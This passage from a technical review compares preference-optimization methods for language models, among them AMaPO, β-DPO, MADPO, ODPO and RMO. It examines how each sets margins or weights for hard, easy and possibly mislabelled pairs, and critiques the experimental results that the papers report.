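Accuracy on Hard comparisons rises by 1.3 points from the smallest batch to the largest, but the length-controlled win rate falls by 5.8. At a batch size of 64, AMaPO no longer beats SimPO's 22.0%. The paper calls this robust, which is hard to reconcile with a drop larger than AMaPO's whole gain. It more convincingly attributes the drop to too much gradient on hard pairs, which makes the policy's probability distribution overly sharp and its answers worse. In the search over β, the log-probabilities of preferred responses similarly fell at high β.

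*FocalPO* (2025) takes the opposite view and reduces the weight of misranked pairs. It multiplies DPO's loss by p^0.05, where p = σ(Δ) is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the labelled preference. This beat DPO, while multiplying the loss by 1 − p to stress misranked pairs did worse than DPO. But the two changes aren't equally strong. Under DPO, the gradient with respect to Δ is 20 times as large at Δ = −3 as at Δ = 3. Differentiating the two modified losses gives ratios of about 15 and 235. The experiment therefore compares a slight shift towards correctly ranked pairs with an extreme shift towards misranked ones, and a moderate shift towards misranked pairs, like AMaPO's, could do better than either.

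FocalPO also has an advantage if some of the misranked pairs are mislabelled. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses this risk with a rule that can reduce a strongly misranked pair's weight to zero.

AMaPO scored below SimPO on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with all four starting models. The gap ranged from 0.1 points on Llama 3 base to 1.2 on Mistral base, where SimPO solved only 2.5% of the problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that a positive margin on correctly ranked pairs may help a policy generate mathematics, although they treat that margin as waste in their diagnosis.

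## Margins adjusted by a separate reward model: MADPO

MADPO (margin-adaptive DPO) identifies hard pairs with a reward model trained beforehand, whereas AMaPO uses the policy's own gaps. Hyung Gyu Rho proposed MADPO in *Margin Adaptive DPO* as a finer-grained alternative to β-DPO.

### β-DPO changes β batch by batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, first tested whether the best β depends on the data. They used Anthropic's HH as a "low gap" dataset because its paired responses tend to be similar. To make a "high gap" dataset, they replaced each rejected response with one written by a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of Pythia-1.4B from 42% to 33% on the low-gap data, but raising β helped on the high-gap data. They conclude that pairs with a small gap need a low β, which lets the policy move further, and pairs with a large gap need a high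 one. However, the datasets differ in more than the gap, because all the rejected responses in the high-gap data come from one small model and the policy could lower its loss just by recognising that model's style.

β-DPO sets β for each batch with the rule

β = β₀ · [1 + α · (average Δ in the batch − M₀)],

where β₀ is usually 0.1, M₀ is a running average of earlier gaps, and Δ is computed with β₀. With α = 0.6, a batch whose average gap is 0.5 above M₀ trains at β = 0.13. The method also drops 20% of each batch at random, favouring pairs with gaps near the average. Very wide gaps tend to drop out because Wu, Xie and colleagues consider them uninformative, and very negative ones because the labels may be wrong.

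On HH, β-DPO raised the win rate from 26.2% to 30.2% with Pythia-410M, from 42.8% to 48.7% with the 1.4B model, and from 51.5% to 57.1% with the 2.8B model. Changing β without filtering added less than a point for the two smaller models and 3.7 points for the largest. The rule may not change β much in practice, because random batches have similar average gaps. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 64 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.125, and with α = 0.6 most batches stay within 15% of the usual β.

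Giving each pair its own β by the same rule lowered the win rate from DPO's 29.2% to 16.8% on a mixture with 40% high-gap data, while using one β per batch raised it to 34.9%. Wu, Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers, which get extreme values of β. With α = 0.6, any pair with a gap more than 1.67 below M₀ gets a negative β, which trains the policy towards the rejected response.

Rho objects that β can turn negative for whole batches too. This is much less likely under the original rule, since the average over 64 pairs would have to fall far enough to make β negative. However, Rho's version of the formula uses the log-probability difference without multiplying it by β₀. With β₀ = 0.1, this makes the deviations ten times as large, so β would be far less stable. If Rho's code follows that formula, it puts the β-DPO baseline in his experiments at a disadvantage.

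### Rescaling the gap or shifting it

As before, h is the change in the log-probability difference since the start of training, so Δ = βh. A margin γ shifts the gap by a fixed amount, whereas β multiplies it, so the effect of changing β depends on whether the gap is positive or negative. The table gives the gradient weight σ(γ − βh) for one pair that training has moved in the wrong direction and one that it has moved far in the right direction.

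| Setting | Weight at h = −10 | Weight at h = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, no margin | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.1, margin of 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.05, no margin | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.2, no margin | 0.88 | 0.002 |

The margin raises both weights. Halving β brings both gaps closer to zero, so both weights move towards 0.50. At h = 0, changing β doesn't change the weight, but adding a margin does.

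β also multiplies the whole gradient, which has led to opposite descriptions of what it does. Wu, Xie and colleagues associate a low β with aggressive updates. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, associate a high β with stronger updates. Each is right about a different stage of training. At h = 0, β = 0.3 pulls ten times as hard as β = 0.03. The two pull about equally at h = 10, and at h = 30 the lower β pulls more than 200 times as hard. A high β therefore moves a pair faster at first, and a low β moves it further in the end. He and colleagues also describe a low β as keeping the policy closer to the reference model, which is the reverse of what follows from the KL penalty.

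He and colleagues prove that a fixed weight on a pair's loss can't reproduce the effect of changing its β. A weight scales the gradient by the same factor throughout training, whereas the effect of β depends on the current gap. This matters for MADPO because it uses fixed weights, which Rho presents as giving hard pairs the effect of a low β and easy pairs the effect of a high one.

### How MADPO weights a pair

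MADPO first trains an ordinary reward model on the preference pairs. The score gap g is that model's reward for the preferred response minus its reward for the other, so g is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label. The policy then trains on

−w(g) · log σ(Δ).

The weight depends on a coefficient

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / [1 + k · e^(λ(|g| − τ))], where k = (c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min).

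The threshold τ separates hard pairs from easy ones. At |g| = τ the coefficient is exactly 1. It rises towards c_max for smaller gaps and falls towards c_min for larger ones, and λ controls how abruptly it changes. The weight is

w(g) = σ(c · g) / σ(g) if g > −τ, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a reward model spreads the work-stress scores five times as widely, so that the near tie has a score gap of 0.5 and the clear pair has a gap of 3.5. With c_max = 2, c_min = 0.5, λ = 1 and τ = 2, MADPO treats the two pairs as follows.

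| | Near tie (hard) | Clear pair (easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient c | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| Weight if the label agrees with the reward model | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Weight if the label disagrees | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gap fitted by DPO | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Gap fitted by MADPO | 0.77 | 3.43 |

The fitted gaps assume that many raters label each pair, that a share σ(g) of them prefer the better response, and that the reward model is exact. For a hard pair, the denominators of the weights cancel the shares of raters, and the average loss becomes

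−σ(cg) log σ(Δ) − σ(−cg) log σ(−Δ).

This is lowest at Δ = cg, while DPO's optimum is Δ = g. The weighting therefore has the same effect on the optimum as a target margin of (c − 1)g whose sign flips with the label. For the near tie, this margin is 0.27. ODPO, by contrast, gives larger margins to pairs with larger score gaps.

For an easy pair, a label that contradicts the reward model has a weight of 1, so only half of the cancellation takes place. The optimum is then

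Δ = log[σ(cg) / σ(−g)] = g + log w(g).

Rho describes the target as cg for every pair, which would cut the clear pair's gap from 3.50 to 2.28, but by this formula the gap falls only to 3.43. With c_min = 0.5, the reduction can never exceed 0.19, and it shrinks towards zero for the easiest pairs because σ(cg) and σ(g) both approach 1. MADPO thus strengthens hard pairs much as intended, but it barely restrains easy ones because it sets the weight to 1 below −τ. Without this rule the target would be cg, but the weights on labels that strongly contradict the reward model would grow without limit.

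With one label per pair, w only changes how strongly the pair affects training. If the reward model agrees with the label, these values of c_max and c_min keep w between 0.83 and 1.21. The effect is much greater when the reward model moderately disagrees, and at τ = 7 a label with g = −3 has a weight of 0.06. At g = −7, the weight is back to 1, so the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly are not down-weighted. How often this matters is uncertain, because the reward model is trained on the same labels and will tend to agree with them.

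How MADPO treats a pair also depends on the scale of the rewards. The original work-stress gaps of 0.1 and 0.7 are below every τ in Rho's search, so MADPO would treat both pairs as hard.

### The theoretical guarantees

If the weight w is at most w_max and doesn't depend on the policy, each pair's loss is a rescaled DPO loss and just as smooth as a function of h. Its slope is at most β · w_max in size, and its second derivative is at most β² · w_max/4. Since the formula keeps w from exceeding 2, the slope for any pair is at most twice what it would be under DPO at the same h. Neither loss is guaranteed to be well behaved as a function of the language model's parameters.

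A second result limits the damage from errors in the reward model. It assumes that

- labels follow Bradley-Terry;
- the reward model's parameters are bounded and sum to zero;
- its rewards and their first and second derivatives are bounded;
- the policy's loss on any pair is bounded.

Then, with high probability, replacing the true reward parameters with the estimated ones changes each training pair's loss by no more than the sum of two terms. With δ model parameters and N training pairs, the first term shrinks in proportion to √(δ/N). The second does not depend on N, so more data doesn't reduce it. It is zero only in special cases, such as when the reward is linear in its parameters.

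The bound is also very loose. Its first term includes a factor of 2 + e^(−4a) + e^(4a), where a is the largest possible reward. If rewards lie between −3 and 3, as in Rho's experiment, this factor is about 163,000. More importantly, the theorem compares two losses for the same policy, so it doesn't bound how much worse the trained policy becomes when the reward model is wrong.

### The sentiment experiment

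Rho trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. He fine-tuned it on 12,000 positive reviews, then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative ones. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, 6(p − 0.5), where p is the probability that the text is positive. Rho labelled each pair with the Gumbel-noise model that underlies ODPO, so the labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

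The MADPO experiments used three datasets. In the "high quality" dataset, the fine-tuned model wrote both responses. In the "low quality" dataset, each pair combined a high-scoring response from the model with a real negative review. The medium dataset had equal numbers of both types of pair. Each method was trained on 10,000 pairs, and the table gives the average true reward on 2,000 held-out prompts.

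| Method | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| IPO | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| β-DPO | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| MADPO | 2.23 | 2.23 | 1.95 |

*Margin Adaptive DPO* reports that MADPO beat β-DPO, the next-best method, by 33.3% on the high-quality data and 10.5% on the low-quality data. The standard errors are around 0.03, so chance in the sampled responses doesn't explain these differences. But the percentages depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. MADPO raised the classifier's average probability from about 78% to 87% on the high-quality data and from 79% to 82.5% on the low-quality data.

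"Quality" here mostly means the size of the score gap. The low-quality pairs have wide gaps, so their labels are the most reliable. Noise reverses 38% of labels at a gap of 0.5 but under 1% at a gap of 5. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about robustness to wrong labels, although Rho presents it partly as a test of noisy data.

A lower β might explain much of the gain. The true score gap can't exceed 6, yet four of the six MADPO settings that Rho tried had τ = 7 or 10. In those runs almost every pair would count as hard, unless the reward model exaggerated the gaps. With τ = 7 and c_max = 2, c is between 1.86 and 2.00 for all gaps up to 4, so the target is about twice DPO's. DPO would reach nearly the same target with β = 0.05. Rho ran DPO and IPO only at β = 0.1, and his ablation attributes MADPO's performance mainly to the amplification of hard pairs. DPO at several lower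 values of β would be the natural comparison. (IPO's poor scores are less surprising than they look. Its target at this β is h = 5 for every pair, while DPO's target for a true gap of 3 is h = 30.)

A task with a known reward has the advantage of measuring the intended result without a language model as judge. It can show that MADPO increases a simple, learnable reward when the theory's assumption about labels holds, but it can't show that the method improves answers whose quality depends on accuracy, helpfulness and length at once, or that it still works when the reward model has systematic biases. The classifier also doesn't check whether the reviews are fluent or varied.

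### Tests on larger models

A June 2026 revision of the paper replaces the sentiment task with summarising Reddit posts. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs labelled by people and had Gemini 3 Flash compare summaries for 1,000 posts at five sampling temperatures. The judge saw each comparison in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. MADPO's advantage over β-DPO in net win rate (wins minus losses) ranged from 2.2 to 11.3 points. With 1,000 posts, the standard error of a net win rate can be as high as 3 points, so the smallest advantage could be chance but the largest probably isn't. The human labels make this better evidence than the sentiment task. Rho cautions that the experiment covers one model family and one task, and doesn't claim that MADPO is better in general.

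Neither version tests MADPO on a chat benchmark. The nearest evidence comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues, who used outside reward models to set β in SimPO for Llama 3 8B Instruct. With the stronger reward model, setting β separately for each pair lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 49.1%, while their batch rule raised it to 54.9%. Their linear rule allows extreme values that MADPO's bounded weights avoid, so the result is stronger evidence against that rule than against adjusting each pair.

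Other methods have had more success setting a separate β for each pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β by checking how the policy's preference would change if β were slightly different, and reports better chat results than existing methods. He et al. had language models grade the size of the difference between the responses in each pair and their confidence in that grade, then set β between 0.03 and 0.3 in proportion to the product of the two. This improved the length-controlled win rate over DPO with a tuned β on two of four chat models. They give clear pairs a high β to make them count for more, whereas β-DPO gives them a high β to make them count for less.

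## Which pairs should get the larger margin

The proposals disagree partly because they set margins from different information.

| Method | What the margin or weight depends on | Pairs it favours |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Nothing, since every pair gets the same constant | None in particular |
| ODPO | The score gap | Clear pairs |
| DPO-PoP | Outside judgements of which preference is stronger, plus the policy's gap on the weaker pair | Clear pairs |
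| MADPO | The score gap from a separate reward model | Near ties |
| AlphaDPO | How far the policy has moved from the reference model | Pairs that training has moved furthest |
| γ-PO | The policy's own gap | Pairs with wide gaps |
| AMaPO | The policy's own gap | Pairs with below-average gaps |

Methods that start from the same information can still favour opposite kinds of pair, as ODPO and MADPO do with a score gap, and γ-PO and AMaPO do with the policy's gap.

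### Four pairs in one batch

The table below applies five of the rules to one batch of four pairs. Pair D is a near tie that the policy ranks in the opposite order to its label, so the label may well be wrong. For simplicity, every loss uses the same Δ, which also stands in for AlphaDPO's measure of movement. The lower rows show gradient weights.

| | A: clear, learned | B: clear, misranked | C: near tie, ranked correctly | D: near tie, misranked |
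|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Implicit gap Δ | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| No margin | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Constant margin of 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| ODPO, offset of half the score gap | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| AlphaDPO, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| AMaPO, β = 3 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.99 |

Only ODPO gives more weight to pair B than to pair D. The other four rules give D the largest weight in the batch, even though its label is the most doubtful.

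B gets more weight than D only if its margin exceeds D's by more than 0.5, the difference between their gaps. ODPO's offsets are 2 for B and 0.25 for D, a difference of 1.75, and an offset of just over a seventh of the score gap would be enough. A margin computed from Δ alone would have to rise faster than Δ, as AlphaDPO's can early in training. It would then give B more weight only because B's gap is less negative. If B's gap were also −1.0, any such margin would give both pairs the same weight.

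D has 40% of the batch's total weight both with no margin and under AMaPO. D's weight was already high and can't go above 1, so AMaPO's main effect is to raise B's share from 34% to 40% and lower the shares of A and C. ODPO reduces D's share to 29%. Compared with the constant margin, AlphaDPO changes A's weight the most and lowers D's by only about 0.02.

γ-PO changes the weights in the same direction as AlphaDPO, with the largest margin for A and the smallest for D. MADPO slightly raises the weights of C and D and lowers those of A and B, as long as its threshold falls between the two score gaps and its reward model agrees with the labels. It therefore leaves D further ahead of B, despite using an outside score. DPO-PoP with random sampling goes furthest the other way. A and B are equally strong preferences, as are C and D, so every usable comparison sets a clear pair against a near tie,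 and the method would train on A and B but never on C or D.

A further method, RMiPO, sides with AMaPO. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, object that a response's log-probability partly reflects how common that response is in general. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" scores well after almost any prompt. They subtract the log-probability that the policy gives the response without the prompt, which leaves the pointwise mutual information between the two. If m is the preferred response's value minus the other's, the margin is

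γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · e^(−max(0, m)).

Every pair with a negative m gets the maximum margin, and the margin shrinks smoothly as m grows, without the jump in AMaPO's formula. If m equalled Δ and the margins ran from 0 to 1.5, the four weights would be 0.14, 0.88, 0.60 and 0.92. Removing the effect of stock phrases may give a better measure of what the policy has learned about a pair, but it doesn't show whether the label is right.

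### Telling a hard pair from a mislabelled one

If B's label is right and D's is wrong, training should raise B's gap and leave D's negative. But hard pairs and mislabelled pairs both have a negative Δ, so the policy's gap alone is not enough to tell them apart.

When the policy disagrees with a label, the more likely explanation depends on whether the policy or the labels are more accurate. Let *a* be the share of pairs the policy ranks correctly and *q* the share of labels that are correct, and assume the two kinds of error are independent. The probability that only the label is wrong is (1 − *q*)*a*, and the probability that only the policy is wrong is *q*(1 − *a*). A labelling error is therefore more likely whenever *a* is greater than *q*.

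If the score gaps above are true reward gaps and one rater labels each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives q = 98% for the clear pairs and 62% for the near ties. The next table shows the chance that a misranked pair has the wrong label.

| Policy's accuracy | Clear pair, such as B | Near tie, such as D |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2% | 41% |
| 75% | 5% | 65% |
| 90% | 14% | 85% |

The chat models that Chen and colleagues measured had accuracies of 53% to 54% with length correction. At that level, even D is more likely to be hard than mislabelled. By 75%, D is more likely to be mislabelled, while B is still almost certainly hard. The assumption of independent errors becomes less realistic as training goes on, because a policy can memorise wrong labels and stop disagreeing with them.

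AMaPO and RMiPO therefore suit data whose labels are more accurate than the policy. Clear pairs meet this condition at almost any stage of training, and near ties meet it early on. Later in training, extra weight on a pair like D would push the policy the wrong way more often than not.

γ-PO and AlphaDPO point in the right direction when the policy is more accurate than the labels, but their protection against wrong labels is slight. A better argument for them might be that learned pairs often have further to go. The policy ranks A correctly, for example, but A's implicit gap is only half its score gap.

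MADPO's extra weight on near ties makes sense if each label comes from many raters or a very accurate judge. The preference is then weak but real, and the policy needs the extra weight to learn it. With a single rater, many of these labels would be wrong.

ODPO needs accurate score gaps whose errors differ from those of the labels. This is hard to achieve because the same reward model often supplies both. In the mislabelled example from *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, the reward model put the wrong answer ahead by 6.2, so the pair's score gap makes it look like pair B rather than pair D. An offset of half the score gap would raise its weight from 0.996 to 0.9998. A second judge can help, but judges disagree about which pairs are clear. *Less is More* found that some pairs built to have the widest gap under one reward model were ambiguous under another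 reward model with similar benchmark results. A constant margin is safer if neither the scores nor the policy's gaps give reliable information about a pair.

A policy's gap is more informative when measured twice. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) compares each pair's gap in the starting model with its gap in a trial model trained on the full dataset, and drops the pair if the gap started negative and fell further. The reasoning is that other pairs should help the policy learn a hard pair but contradict a mislabelled one. This could separate B from D without an outside score, but it would miss a wrong label that the trial model memorises and discard a correct pair that differs from most of the data. AlphaDPO also measures how the gap moves, but uses the result only to adjust the margin slightly.

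### Selecting pairs by their gaps

Experiments on data selection test these ideas in a more extreme form, because dropping a pair sets its weight to zero. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* proposes selecting pairs by their "alignment potential",

|score gap| − |Δ|.

At DPO's optimum, the implicit gap equals the true reward gap, so the difference between them measures how much the policy still has to learn. The simpler formula, score gap − Δ, gives 2, 4.5, 0 and 1.5 for A, B, C and D. Taking absolute values changes these to 2, 3.5, 0 and −0.5. B still ranks first, but D drops from third to last.

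Taking the absolute value of Δ is meant to guard against wrong labels. For the mislabelled example, the simpler formula gives 11.7, nearly seven times its average over the dataset, while alignment potential gives 0.7, below its average of about 1.3. The drawback is that a clear pair with Δ = −3 gets the same value as one with Δ = 3, so the rule treats a badly misranked pair as if the policy had learned it. The benefit seems to have outweighed this drawback on the dataset tested, where GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels noticeably more often on the top 10% of pairs by alignment potential than on the top 10% by the simpler formula.

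The main comparison used SimPO to train Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B chat models on the 40% of pairs (about 24,000) ranked highest by each measure. Compared with training on a random 40%, selecting pairs by alignment potential raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. The gains on Arena-Hard were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting only for wide score gaps or only for narrow implicit gaps also beat random selection, but by less.

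In a later experiment, the researchers started with 10,000 pairs and added another 10,000, selected from responses to newly written prompts. Selecting the additions by alignment potential instead of score gap raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.6 to 2.9 points on Llama 3, but by only 0.1 to 0.6 points on Gemma 2. With DPO on Llama 3, adding 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback pairs worked about as well as adding the pairs with the highest alignment potential (42.7% against 42.8%).

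The paper also proves that always training on the pair with the largest error takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof assumes that every response has its own adjustable parameter and that training uses exact preference probabilities instead of noisy labels. It therefore supports focusing on hard pairs when the labels are reliable, but doesn't cover the case where B and D are hard to tell apart.

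*Less is More* proposes a method, BeeS, that converts each gap into a probability that the label is right, then combines the probabilities as if the sources were independent. Probabilities of 0.9 from a reward model and 0.3 from an implicit gap combine to 0.79, while two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99. BeeS would therefore rank A above B, while alignment potential ranks B above A. The paper reports that Llama, Mistral and Qwen models scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the best 10% of UltraFeedback than when trained on all of it.

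Both rules can work because they use the implicit gap for different purposes. BeeS takes the gap from a small model trained with DPO on a sample of the data and uses it as a second check on the label. Alignment potential takes it from the model that is about to be trained and uses it mainly to measure what that model still has to learn. A pair that the small model separates widely may still be new to the larger one. But in the BeeS paper, implicit gaps from 1B and 3B Llama models correlated strongly, so a pair that is easy for one model may often be easy for another. The correlation is also a reason not to treat gaps from two such models as independent evidence about a label.

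### Wide gaps or better preferred responses

A wide score gap often means that the preferred response is very good, so selecting pairs by gap also changes what the policy learns to imitate. To separate the two effects, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model's scores to create versions of UltraFeedback in which the quality of the preferred responses and the gap varied independently. They trained an 8B Llama 3.1 model with DPO on these versions and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

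| Change to the training pairs | Average score of preferred responses | Average score gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better preferred responses, wide gaps | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 |
| Better preferred responses, narrow gaps | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 |
| Wider gaps, same preferred responses | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 |
| Wider gaps, same preferred responses | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 |

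Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas wider gaps added 0.8 to 1.4, even though the changes in quality and gap were of similar size on the reward model's scale. Per unit of reward-model score, quality added 2.3 to 4.0 points and the gap added 0.3 to 0.9.

In another test, the preferred response was always the best of five. Changing the rejected response from the second best to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. When the rejected response was always the worst, changing the preferred one from the second worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Fine-tuning the model on the best responses alone gave a win rate of 35.8%.

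Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for DPO's optimum. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the trained policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) · [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β).

Making the rejected responses worse mostly changes π_l for responses that π_w rarely produces. The ratio π_w/π_l is already low there, so the policy changes little. Some gap between the two distributions is necessary, because when they are nearly the same, the ratio is close to 1 everywhere and DPO has almost nothing to learn from.

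These experiments changed the responses, not the margin, so they don't directly test ODPO, but they weaken a common argument for it. If training on clear pairs works well mainly because their preferred responses are good, giving those pairs larger margins won't reproduce the benefit. A larger margin also can't make up for a mediocre preferred response, and a score-gap rule gives low priority to a pair of excellent responses.

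### Near ties as examples to imitate

A near tie between two good responses may be more useful as an example than as a comparison. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, first divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. AlpacaEval 2 results got worse as the gaps narrowed. The policy also learned to separate the near ties more slowly. (By itself, this doesn't show that narrow gaps are harmful, since the groups may also have differed in the quality of their preferred responses.)

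MixDPO is designed to counter likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses. It sorts the pairs from the widest score gap to the narrowest and applies DPO until the gap falls below 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the preferred response and ignores the other. A wrong label then does less damage, because the policy imitates a response that is only slightly worse than the other one. Adjusting the margin cannot have this effect, because it only changes how hard the loss pushes the two responses apart.

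With GPT-4.1 as the judge, MixDPO changed the results for Llama 3 8B as follows.

| Measure | DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 9.4 | 14.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 20.4 | 16.6 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.2 |

MixDPO lost almost 4 points on Arena-Hard, although Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. They also say that the fine-tuning stage counteracts overly long answers, but the length correction takes 22 points off MixDPO's win rate and only 7 off DPO's, which suggests that MixDPO's answers on this model were longer than DPO's. On Mistral 7B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 5.1% to 7.7% and left the Arena-Hard score almost unchanged.

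The most relevant comparison kept the DPO stage the same and varied only the treatment of the near ties. Fine-tuning on their preferred responses gave a notably better length-controlled win rate than discarding them, but the benefit depended heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduced the win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, where about half of the dataset goes to fine-tuning, the win rate was 3.8%, roughly the same as before preference training. Pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 may therefore contain useful comparisons. However, the fine-tuning stage comes last, so the drop may instead occur because a longer stage undoes what DPO taught the model.

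### Reshaping the gaps across a dataset: RMO

RMO (reward margin optimization) filters suspicious pairs, removes some of the pairs that the trial model still separates poorly, arranges the remaining pairs into more varied batches, and adds a loss term that widens the gap within each pair. Ru and colleagues tested it with DPO on four models of 1B to 3B parameters, using 8,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH. The win rates are length-controlled percentages on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, but each model is compared with its own starting version.

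| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, batches with similar gaps | 49.7 | 49.7 | 56.7 | 54.7 |
| DPO, random batches | 54.0 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| DPO, random batches, filtered pairs | 56.1 | 53.7 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| DPO, varied batches | 56.4 | 53.8 | 59.2 | 59.7 |
| Full RMO | 59.8 | 55.7 | 62.4 | 61.3 |

The full method beat DPO with random batches by 5.6 points on average, and by 4.9 points on the raw win rate. The paper's text gives average gains of 3.4 and 5.2 points, which don't match its results. Filtering out 6% of the pairs added 2.8 points with random batches, but only 0.9 when the batches were already varied.

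The printed formula for thinning out pairs does the opposite of what the text describes. It keeps nearly every pair with a gap close to zero and discards those with wide gaps. The text is probably right, because the gaps on these models have a standard deviation of around 140, so discarding every pair with a gap wider than the threshold of 14 would remove most of the dataset, not 6%.

To build varied batches, RMO sorts the pairs by gap and assigns them to batches in turn, then swaps pairs between batches whenever this increases the variance within them. This raised the win rate by 3.1 points on average without changing the labels or margins. Higher variance alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the varied batches had only 7% to 8% more variance than random ones, while batches of similar pairs had about 97% less and lost only 1.5 points. The gain may come more from every varied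 batch having nearly the same average gap, which would make the direction of successive updates more consistent. If so, the same arrangement might help AMaPO, whose margins depend on the average gap in each batch.

RMO computes its gaps from total log-probabilities without a reference model, so the gaps partly reflect answer length. Some of the variety in the batches therefore comes from how much the two answers in each pair differ in length, and a negative starting gap is weak evidence that the model prefers the worse answer.

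The extra loss term is

λ · σ((median gap − gap) / 125).

The term's slope is steepest at the median and falls off on both sides, although Ru and colleagues present it as a penalty on pairs below the median. A pair 125 units below the median gets 79% of the maximum extra push, and one 375 units below gets 18%. The term therefore helps pairs near the median most and gives little help to those that the policy ranks most wrongly. This is the opposite of AMaPO's priority, and it is safer if the most wrongly ranked pairs are mislabelled. Raising λ from 0 to 3 kept improving accuracy on preference pairs, but the win rate peaked at λ = 2.

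## Whether the choice of margin changes alignment and generalisation

Most of the gains described so far come from the papers that introduced each method. Tests by other groups are rarer and less favourable. In Cho and colleagues' test, for example, γ-PO won only about half of its comparisons with plain DPO. Deng and colleagues also tested AlphaDPO, as a baseline in the AMaPO paper.

### AlphaDPO as another group's baseline

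The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Starting model | Length-controlled: DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | Raw: SimPO | AlphaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 46.6 | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| Mistral base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 17.2 | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 33.8 |

On the length-controlled measure, AlphaDPO beats SimPO by about 2 points on each Instruct model, roughly ties on Llama 3 base, and loses by 4.3 points on Mistral base. The four differences average close to zero. AlphaDPO's raw win rate is on average 2.4 points lower than SimPO's, but its MT-Bench score is 0.1 or 0.2 higher on every model.

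Wu and colleagues had tested AlphaDPO only on chat models, so this comparison adds most on the base models. These are trained on an existing dataset whose responses come from many different models. With such responses, how far training has moved the policy on a pair may be a poorer guide to the margin that pair should have. Tuning could also explain why AlphaDPO did worse. Deng and colleagues report tuning every baseline, but they had less reason than Wu and colleagues to find AlphaDPO's best settings.

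The Instruct results are weaker confirmation than they look. On Llama 3, AlphaDPO's 46.6% is the same figure Wu and colleagues published, and SimPO's score matches Meng and colleagues'. If Deng and colleagues copied both figures, the comparison is between runs by two different groups.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It compares DPO with 19 related losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five random seeds for each. (A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data.) It measures accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems on which SimPO had made Llama 3 less accurate. These are some of the results, in per cent.

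| Loss | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 |

With 19 comparisons, one is likely to look significant by chance, so the study lowers the threshold for significance from p = 0.05 to p = 0.0026. Only SimPO's result meets the lower threshold, and SimPO performs worse than DPO.

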